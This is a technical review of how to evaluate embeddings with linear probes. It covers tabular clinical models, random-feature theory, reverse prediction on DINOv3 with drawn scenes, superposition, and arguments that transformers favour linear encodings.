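The study tested five neural networks designed for tabular data on four datasets and used principal components as one of several simple baselines. On the largest dataset, with 30,000 records, principal components scored 39.7% higher than TransTab, a transformer. They also scored 4.8% higher on a UK dataset and about the same on a COVID-19 dataset. But on 500 records from an Iraqi hospital, TransTab scored more than 125% higher.

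The percentages are hard to interpret because the weights of the four measures differ between datasets. An optimisation procedure set them to make the average score high, with a penalty for relying too heavily on one measure. The first measure counts for 58% of the score on the COVID-19 data but only 23% on the Iraqi data. Fixed weights might change some of the rankings.

Even a perfect score would not show what any single coordinate represents, because rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the distances between patients. A low score can also occur when the embedding still contains the laboratory values. For example, stretching an embedding tenfold along one direction would change which patients are neighbours, but an unpenalised linear probe could still recover every value.

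The raw distances can also give some differences too much weight. A blood count includes several measures of red cells that researchers can calculate from one another. For example, average cell volume is the haematocrit divided by the number of red cells. If every column counts equally, differences in red cells count several times, and an embedding that removed this repetition would score lower because its distances would match the raw ones less closely.

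### Predicting values the model has not seen

Xiang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of laboratory values among these studies. They hid one measurement at a time, had the model reconstruct it from the rest of the record, and compared the result with the true value. As a baseline, they ran XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, on the same task.

| Hidden measurement | R², transformer | R², XGBoost |
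|---|---|---|
| Base excess (acid balance) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sodium | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Creatinine | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| White blood cells | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Potassium | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Magnesium | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The transformer had the higher R² for all 20 measurements compared, but the median gain was only about 0.03, so most of the information is easy to extract from the raw record.

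Several of the highest scores are for values that can be calculated from others. For example, the record also includes the anion gap, which is usually sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. If the gap is 12, chloride is 104 and bicarbonate is 24, sodium must be 140. The model also receives the previous result of each test, which is a good guide to slowly changing values such as creatinine. Using that result as the prediction would be an even simpler baseline than XGBoost.

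The test shows that the model can infer missing values, but a four-layer decoder does the final step. It is unclear how much of the calculation happens in the decoder and whether any value lies along one direction of the embedding. Training a ridge probe to predict the hidden value from the frozen patient embedding would answer the second question.

The researchers moved the model to a second dataset without retraining it, then used linear probes on its frozen embeddings to predict acute kidney injury and death in hospital. For kidney injury, which they defined from creatinine measurements, the probe reached an AUC of 0.697, well above the 0.527 of the same network with random weights. But logistic regression on the raw record reached 0.748, so for this outcome a linear model could get less information from a single embedding of 64 numbers than from the original measurements. For deaths in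 hospital, the probe and the regression were about equal, at 0.731 and 0.727.

#### Forecasts at another hospital

Ji and colleagues come closest to predicting laboratory values from patient embeddings across hospitals. They trained a network to forecast the next 24 hours of all variables, including laboratory tests, from the frozen Record2Vec embedding, then applied it to patients in a different hospital system without further training. They compared Record2Vec with the raw measurements, with gaps filled in, and with embeddings from other models.

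| Training data | Error at the new hospital, Record2Vec | Best other embedding model | Raw data, gaps filled with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital itself | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| HiRID (another hospital) | 0.183 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| MIMIC-IV (another hospital) | 0.242 | 0.269 | 4.839 |

Record2Vec had the lowest error in every row, but its error was 11 to 14 times higher when the training data came from elsewhere. The hospitals record different variables, which may explain part of the increase. The summaries seem to help only a little, since putting the measurements into a fixed text template gave errors of 0.195 and 0.263 in the last two rows.

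The errors also combine laboratory tests with vital signs and treatments, so they don't show which values the embedding preserves. A model could forecast heart rate well but retain no information about potassium. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check individual variables. Their separate "lab" task is no substitute, because it predicts whether doctors will order ten common blood tests, not what the results will be.

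#### Age and sex

Ji and colleagues also probed the embeddings for age and sex to check for privacy risks. They report that both signals were generally weaker than in the raw data or about the same. Errors in predicting age were similar to or higher than the baselines. Unlike the prompts used to study stated ages in language models, the summaries rarely mention a patient's age, so the probe had to infer it from the measurements.

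The result for sex is much less informative. The probe predicted the same sex for all patients with every method, including the raw measurements. The raw data includes haemoglobin and creatinine, which are both higher in men on average, so the failure is better evidence of a weak probe than of embeddings that lack information about sex. A useful privacy test would need a probe that can at least recover sex from the raw measurements.

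## Images whose true properties are known exactly

Researchers know the properties of a computer-drawn picture exactly because they choose them before a program draws it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) used such pictures to test what a high probe score shows about an image transformer. A linear probe on Meta's DINOv3 image model recovered the positions of people and animals with an R² of 0.88, but those positions accounted for only 18% of the variance in the embeddings. A probe can therefore read a property very well even if most of the variance in the embeddings comes from something else. In theory, a large enough network with random weights would also pass the probe test.

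### Why random networks can pass a linear probe

Each unit in an untrained network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. A probe is trained to fit a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough units, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function.

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht turned this into a practical method by passing data through random cosines and fitting a ridge regression to the results. On one classification task, 500 cosines gave an error rate of 14.9%, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel machine, a much slower non-linear method.

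In symbols, let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a unit with random weights ω for the input x. Suppose that a property z equals an average over all possible random units, each multiplied by a suitable number β(ω):

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ_ω(x)

A network with d random units contains a sample from this average, so a probe can predict

ẑ(x) = (1/d)(β(ω₁)ψ_ω₁(x) + … + β(ω_d)ψ_ω_d(x))

As in an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a more accurate average. The expected squared error is at most K²B²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have and B² is the average of β². Properties that change abruptly with the input need a larger B². Kutluozen and colleagues show that, for k properties, the error stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

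d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ)

For example, with K² = 2 and B² = 5 for one standardised property, 2,000 units are enough for a probe to reach an R² of at least 0.95 with 90% probability, if there is enough data to fit it.

This guarantee is of little use when B² is very large. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that approximating even a single ordinary neuron can require the number of random units, or the size of the probe's weights, to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) proves that a very wide class of functions can be approximated with enough random units, but that applying one simple function to the result of another can make the task much harder. In a hard case from Rahimi and Recht's own results, 5,000 cosines gave an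 error rate of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method.

The untrained control shows how well a probe can recover the property from a given number of random units. But a trained network that beats the control could still be a rich collection of curved functions, from which a probe can extract the property along with many others. Checking for this requires measuring how much of the embedding the property accounts for.

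### Predicting the embedding from the properties

Reverse prediction uses an encoding probe, which predicts the embedding from the properties. If f(x) is the embedding, z(x) the list of properties, and W and μ the best weights and offsets, then

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

where E is the average over all inputs. The result is the share of the embedding's total variance that is linear in the properties.

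Each image is a row of eleven pixels, one black and the rest white, and the black pixel is equally likely to be in any of the eleven places. The pixels serve as an embedding with eleven coordinates, each 1 if its pixel is black and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights 1, 2, …, 11 gives the black pixel's position exactly, so the forward R² (the ordinary probe score) is 1.

But a linear function of position predicts the pixels badly. The middle pixel is black only when the dot is in the middle, so a straight line in position explains none of its variance. Even for the last pixel, the best line explains only a quarter. The total variance of the pixels is 10/11 and position linearly accounts for 1/11, so the reverse R² is 0.1. Only position varies in these images, so a low reverse R² may mean that the embedding represents the same property along a curve, rather than that it represents other properties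 too.

#### The ceiling and spectral concentration

A single property can account for only one direction of variance, so even the best possible reverse R² may be low. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that r properties, not counting redundant ones, cannot account for more than the r strongest principal components do:

ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Here each λ is the variance along one component, in decreasing order. In the row of pixels, ten components have equal variance, so the ceiling is also 0.1, and position reaches it.

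Spectral concentration measures whether the strongest components are the ones that follow the properties. It is the share of a component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains, averaged over the r strongest components.

Suppose one coordinate holds a property with variance 1, and the other coordinates are unrelated to it and have a total variance of 9. A probe can read the property perfectly, but the reverse R² is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, regardless of how the variance of 9 is divided among the other coordinates.

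| How the other variance is divided | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate with variance 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 90 coordinates with variance 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, something else dominates the embedding. In the second, the property is the strongest single influence among many weak ones.

Reverse prediction comes from neuroscience, where researchers had long judged image models by how well they predict brain activity. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar found that models explained about half of the variance in neurons from monkeys' visual cortex, but the neurons did not predict many of the models' units. The neurons of two monkeys predicted each other about equally well. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the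 parts of a model that match the brain also predict human behaviour better. A low reverse score is less surprising when the predictors are a dozen properties rather than a brain's neurons, because nobody expects a dozen numbers to explain a whole embedding.

### A simulation with a known answer

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the scores on a small network, using points in a square. The two known properties of each point were its horizontal and vertical position. They turned each point into 256 random cosines and passed these through a two-layer network whose embedding had up to 1,024 coordinates. In some runs they left the weights random, and in others they trained the network to output the position through a final linear layer.

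Some of the trained networks also had weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If position has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction of the embedding, the final layer can read it with a weight of 1. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the layer needs a weight of 10 to get the same output, which makes the penalty 100 times larger. Weight decay should therefore push position onto directions with high variance.

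| Network with 1,024 coordinates | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | close to 1 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | about 0.25 | 0.71 |

The three networks have identical forward scores, so a probe cannot distinguish them, but their reverse R² values differ. The untrained network reached a forward R² of nearly 1 with only about 100 coordinates.

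The other scores separate the networks less well. The untrained network reaches about 80% of its ceiling and the network trained without weight decay reaches 98%, so anyone who looked only at this share would miss much of the difference. Spectral concentration in the untrained network also rises with the number of coordinates, from 0.16 with four to 0.71 with 1,024. The untrained network's reverse R² of 0.2 may mostly come from its input, since the position already explained 25% of the variance in the cosines.

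The researchers also trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out. R² was 1.00 for the network with weight decay and 0.89 for the untrained one. A probe can therefore work outside its training range even on random features, if the network is large and the property is simple.

### Drawn scenes with people and animals

For tests on real image models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes that each contain four people and two animals. Twenty numbers determine a scene: twelve give the positions of the six figures, and the other eight give the direction each person faces and their skin colour. A program draws every layout in two styles, an underwater world with a dolphin and a turtle and a Western world with two horses. Each style has 10,000 scenes, half of them for training the probes.

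The probes predicted the twelve positions from the 768-coordinate embedding of a summary token. With a fixed ridge penalty, the forward R² was 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for the same network with random weights. The fixed penalty put the untrained network at a disadvantage because its embeddings vary much less. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66. Even so, a random embedding of this size doesn't guarantee a high probe score, especially for the small animals.

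Reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained network. In the underwater scenes, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% without training. Capturing 90% of the variance that the positions predict took the top 17 principal components in DINOv3 and the top 55 to 59 in untrained networks.

Unlike photographs, these images differ in only twenty numbers, so the other 82% of DINOv3's variance must come from the people's facing directions and skin colours, or from nonlinear functions of the twenty numbers, such as whether two figures overlap. Reverse prediction from all twenty numbers would help separate these explanations.

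#### Comparison with the pixels

Kutluozen and colleagues also computed the scores directly on the pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows scores averaged over the two styles, and the scores for the two networks use cross-validated penalties.

| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
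| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

A linear probe predicts the figures' positions more accurately from the pixels than from DINOv3. Each figure moves within its own lane, so a weighted sum of the pixels in that lane gives its position, much as it does for the dot in the row of eleven.

DINOv3's reverse R² is only slightly higher than that of the pixels, and its share of the ceiling is lower. Averaging DINOv3's embeddings over all parts of the image raises its reverse R² to 0.28 and its share of the ceiling to 47%, still only slightly above the pixels' 42%. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude from the comparison with random weights that training adds structure aligned with the properties. This is true relative to the untrained network, which makes the positions harder to read than they were in the picture, but the comparison with pixels supports it less.

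#### Transfer between drawing styles

If DINOv3 represents position in a general way, a probe trained on underwater scenes should also work on Western ones. Like the test on held-out continents for place names, this checks whether a direction works outside the setting where the probe learned it. The researchers subtracted each style's average embedding before applying the probe, so that an overall difference between the styles would not affect the result.

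When embeddings were averaged over the image, the correlation between true and predicted positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and 0.51 and 0.23 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues regard this gap of about 0.4 in both tests as their strongest evidence that training produces directions for position that don't depend on style.

A constant gap can still hide a large loss. Judging by the squared correlations, DINOv3's probe explains about 83% of the variance within a style but only 42% across styles. The probe also gets the scale wrong in the new style, and its uncorrected R² on the summary embedding was −58.8. After the researchers rescaled its output using half of the scenes in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

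Results for other image models were mixed. In CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, the correlation across styles was 0.34, barely above the 0.31 for an untrained copy. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the untrained copy did better than the trained one, at 0.46 against 0.27. A probe's success in a second style therefore does not always result from training.

#### Larger models

Within the DINOv3 family, larger models locate the figures more accurately, but the positions account for less of their variance.

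| DINOv3 model | Coordinates | Forward R² | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

A general-purpose model benefits from representing more than any one set of properties, and a larger model can represent more of them. The large model's information about position is no worse, but the model also represents more properties besides position. Judging by probe accuracy alone, one would have wrongly concluded that position had become more central to the larger models.

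The untrained scores also rise with size, as random-feature theory predicts, and the advantage of training falls from 0.41 to 0.17. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only three models and they differ in more than their number of coordinates. But it suggests that untrained controls become more important as embeddings grow.

### Where the untrained network scores higher

On three standard sets of single-object images, the untrained network often gets better reverse scores than the trained one. The table compares DINOv3 with random-weight copies.

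| Benchmark | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Share of ceiling, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

When there is one object on a plain background, its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network that stays close to its input will also score highly. The untrained network's variance is also concentrated in very few directions, with a participation ratio of 1.9 on dSprites and 3.8 on 3D Shapes. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high reverse R² as necessary for claiming that a set of properties dominates an embedding, but not as proof that training produced that structure.

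The result can also depend on how the researchers write the properties as numbers. When they gave angles as a sine and a cosine and left out unordered categories such as shape, DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's. When they replaced every property with a rank from lowest to highest, it was 0.08 higher than the untrained network's. The sign of the difference was the same under all three ways of writing the properties in only four of the six pairings of model (DINOv3 or CLIP) and benchmark.

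Photographs gave results closer to those from SVG-World. On 20,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained copies. The forward R² was only about 0.4, so many of these attributes were hard for a linear probe to read.

### What a low reverse score leaves open

A property can matter to a model even if it accounts for little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by two unrelated properties, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is not. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both properties. In the embedding just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Reverse prediction of that embedding from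 the hard property alone would therefore give an R² of about 0.05, at most a tenth of the ceiling, although half of the network's task depends on that property.

Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning explains part of it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, raises the possibility that the most interesting signals in the brain also lie in directions with little variance. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, all but two directions in their network have no effect on its output, so such a score would mostly count irrelevant directions.

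Reverse R² therefore measures how prominent a property is, not whether the model uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues did not intervene on the model, but they make the testable prediction that steering with directions from low-scoring embeddings will work in familiar situations and fail more often when properties occur in new combinations.

#### Curved encodings

Reverse prediction also gives low scores to properties that lie along a curve, as days of the week and numbers do in language models. Suppose an embedding has just two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is an angle spread evenly from −180° to 180°. The embedding represents the angle perfectly and contains nothing else. But a straight line in θ explains 61% of the variance of sin θ and none of the variance of cos θ, so the reverse R² is 0.30. Using sin θ and cos θ as the predictors instead of θ raises the reverse R² to 1.

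Hue is a real example of a circular property, because it runs from red through the other colours back to red. In an earlier set of drawn faces, a linear probe on DINOv3 predicted hue worst near the two ends of the scale, where it could not represent the return to red. A low score for one way of writing a property as numbers is therefore weak evidence about how other ways would score.

#### Linear encodings that defeat a probe

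The opposite failure can occur under superposition, when a network stores more properties than it has coordinates. A linear probe may then be unable to read a property exactly, even if that property adds its own fixed direction to the embedding.

The sparse-autoencoder example has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one property is active at a time, a linear probe must have weights (1, 0) to read the first property correctly when the first or second is active. But when the third property has the value 5, the embedding is (3, 4), and the probe outputs 3 for the first property instead of 0. A non-linear probe could avoid this error, because the second coordinate is always 0 when the first property is active.

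*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the difference can be. With a million possible properties, of which 100 are active at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 coordinates and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures omit constant factors, so they show only the rough scale. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes storing properties linearly from reading them linearly, and proves that even with linear reading, the number of properties can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

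In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on combinations of properties that never occurred together in training. With up to 500 properties, linear probes were right 83% of the time. A method that first learned the directions and then searched for the few active properties in each embedding reached 92%. With many more properties, this method failed to learn the right directions and was less accurate than the probes.

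On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the same method averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. Those tasks don't hold out combinations, so they can't show whether probes on real language models fail in the same way.

### Does the transformer's design favour linear encodings?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes work on language models because a transformer reads its own embeddings linearly. The output matrix takes weighted sums of the last embedding's components, and attention, once its weights are computed, passes on weighted sums of other tokens' embeddings. They argue that any property that has to pass through these parts must lie along the same directions in every context.

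The proof starts with a property whose value part of the model computes as w·h, where h is the embedding and w is a fixed list of weights. If two contexts have the same value, then w·h₁ = w·h₂, so the difference h₁ − h₂ is perpendicular to w. Only the component of h along w therefore affects the value, and w is the same in every context.

However, the theorem covers only properties that meet the paper's definition of "communicable", which already requires a weighted sum of the embedding to give the property's value in every context. The conclusion is therefore largely built into the definition. A wide random network from which a probe can read a property meets the same condition, so the theorem cannot distinguish learned structure from a rich set of random features. It also doesn't establish how much variance lies along w.

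Some parts of the architecture also read embeddings nonlinearly. For instance, a feed-forward layer can compute whether two numbers have the same sign, which no weighted sum of them reveals. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that properties that affect how attention weights tokens may not follow their rule. A model's output layer only has to extract scores for possible next tokens, so it doesn't directly need latitude or age to be encoded linearly.

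In another of their experiments, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 with a non-linear output layer instead of the usual linear one. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same embeddings was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A transformer with a non-linear output layer can therefore use information that a linear probe mostly misses. This supports the view that a linear output layer encourages linear encodings, at least of the answers the model has to give.

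In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, both trained networks had a linear output layer and a forward R² of 1.000. In the network trained without weight decay, though, about a fifth of the embedding's variance was not linear in the position. So a linear output layer can make a property readable without making the whole embedding linear in it.

Saurez and colleagues' tests on language models are better evidence than the theorem, because they check whether a direction works for new wordings. The researchers took the embedding of a class name such as "mammal" or "bird", subtracted the average over the classes, and used the result to classify species names without labelled examples. Llama-3-8B reached 84% accuracy on six classes of animals and 52% on six emotions, where guessing gives 17%. GPT-2 Small reached 25% on animals.

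These figures come from the best of a model's many attention heads, apparently chosen on the same examples, which inflates them. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small guessed independently, the best would still reach about 22% on average on the 300 animals. Llama's result is far too high for this selection effect to explain, so some of its directions do carry over from a class name to members of the class. The tests include neither an untrained control nor reverse prediction, so they don't show how prominent those directions are in the embeddings.
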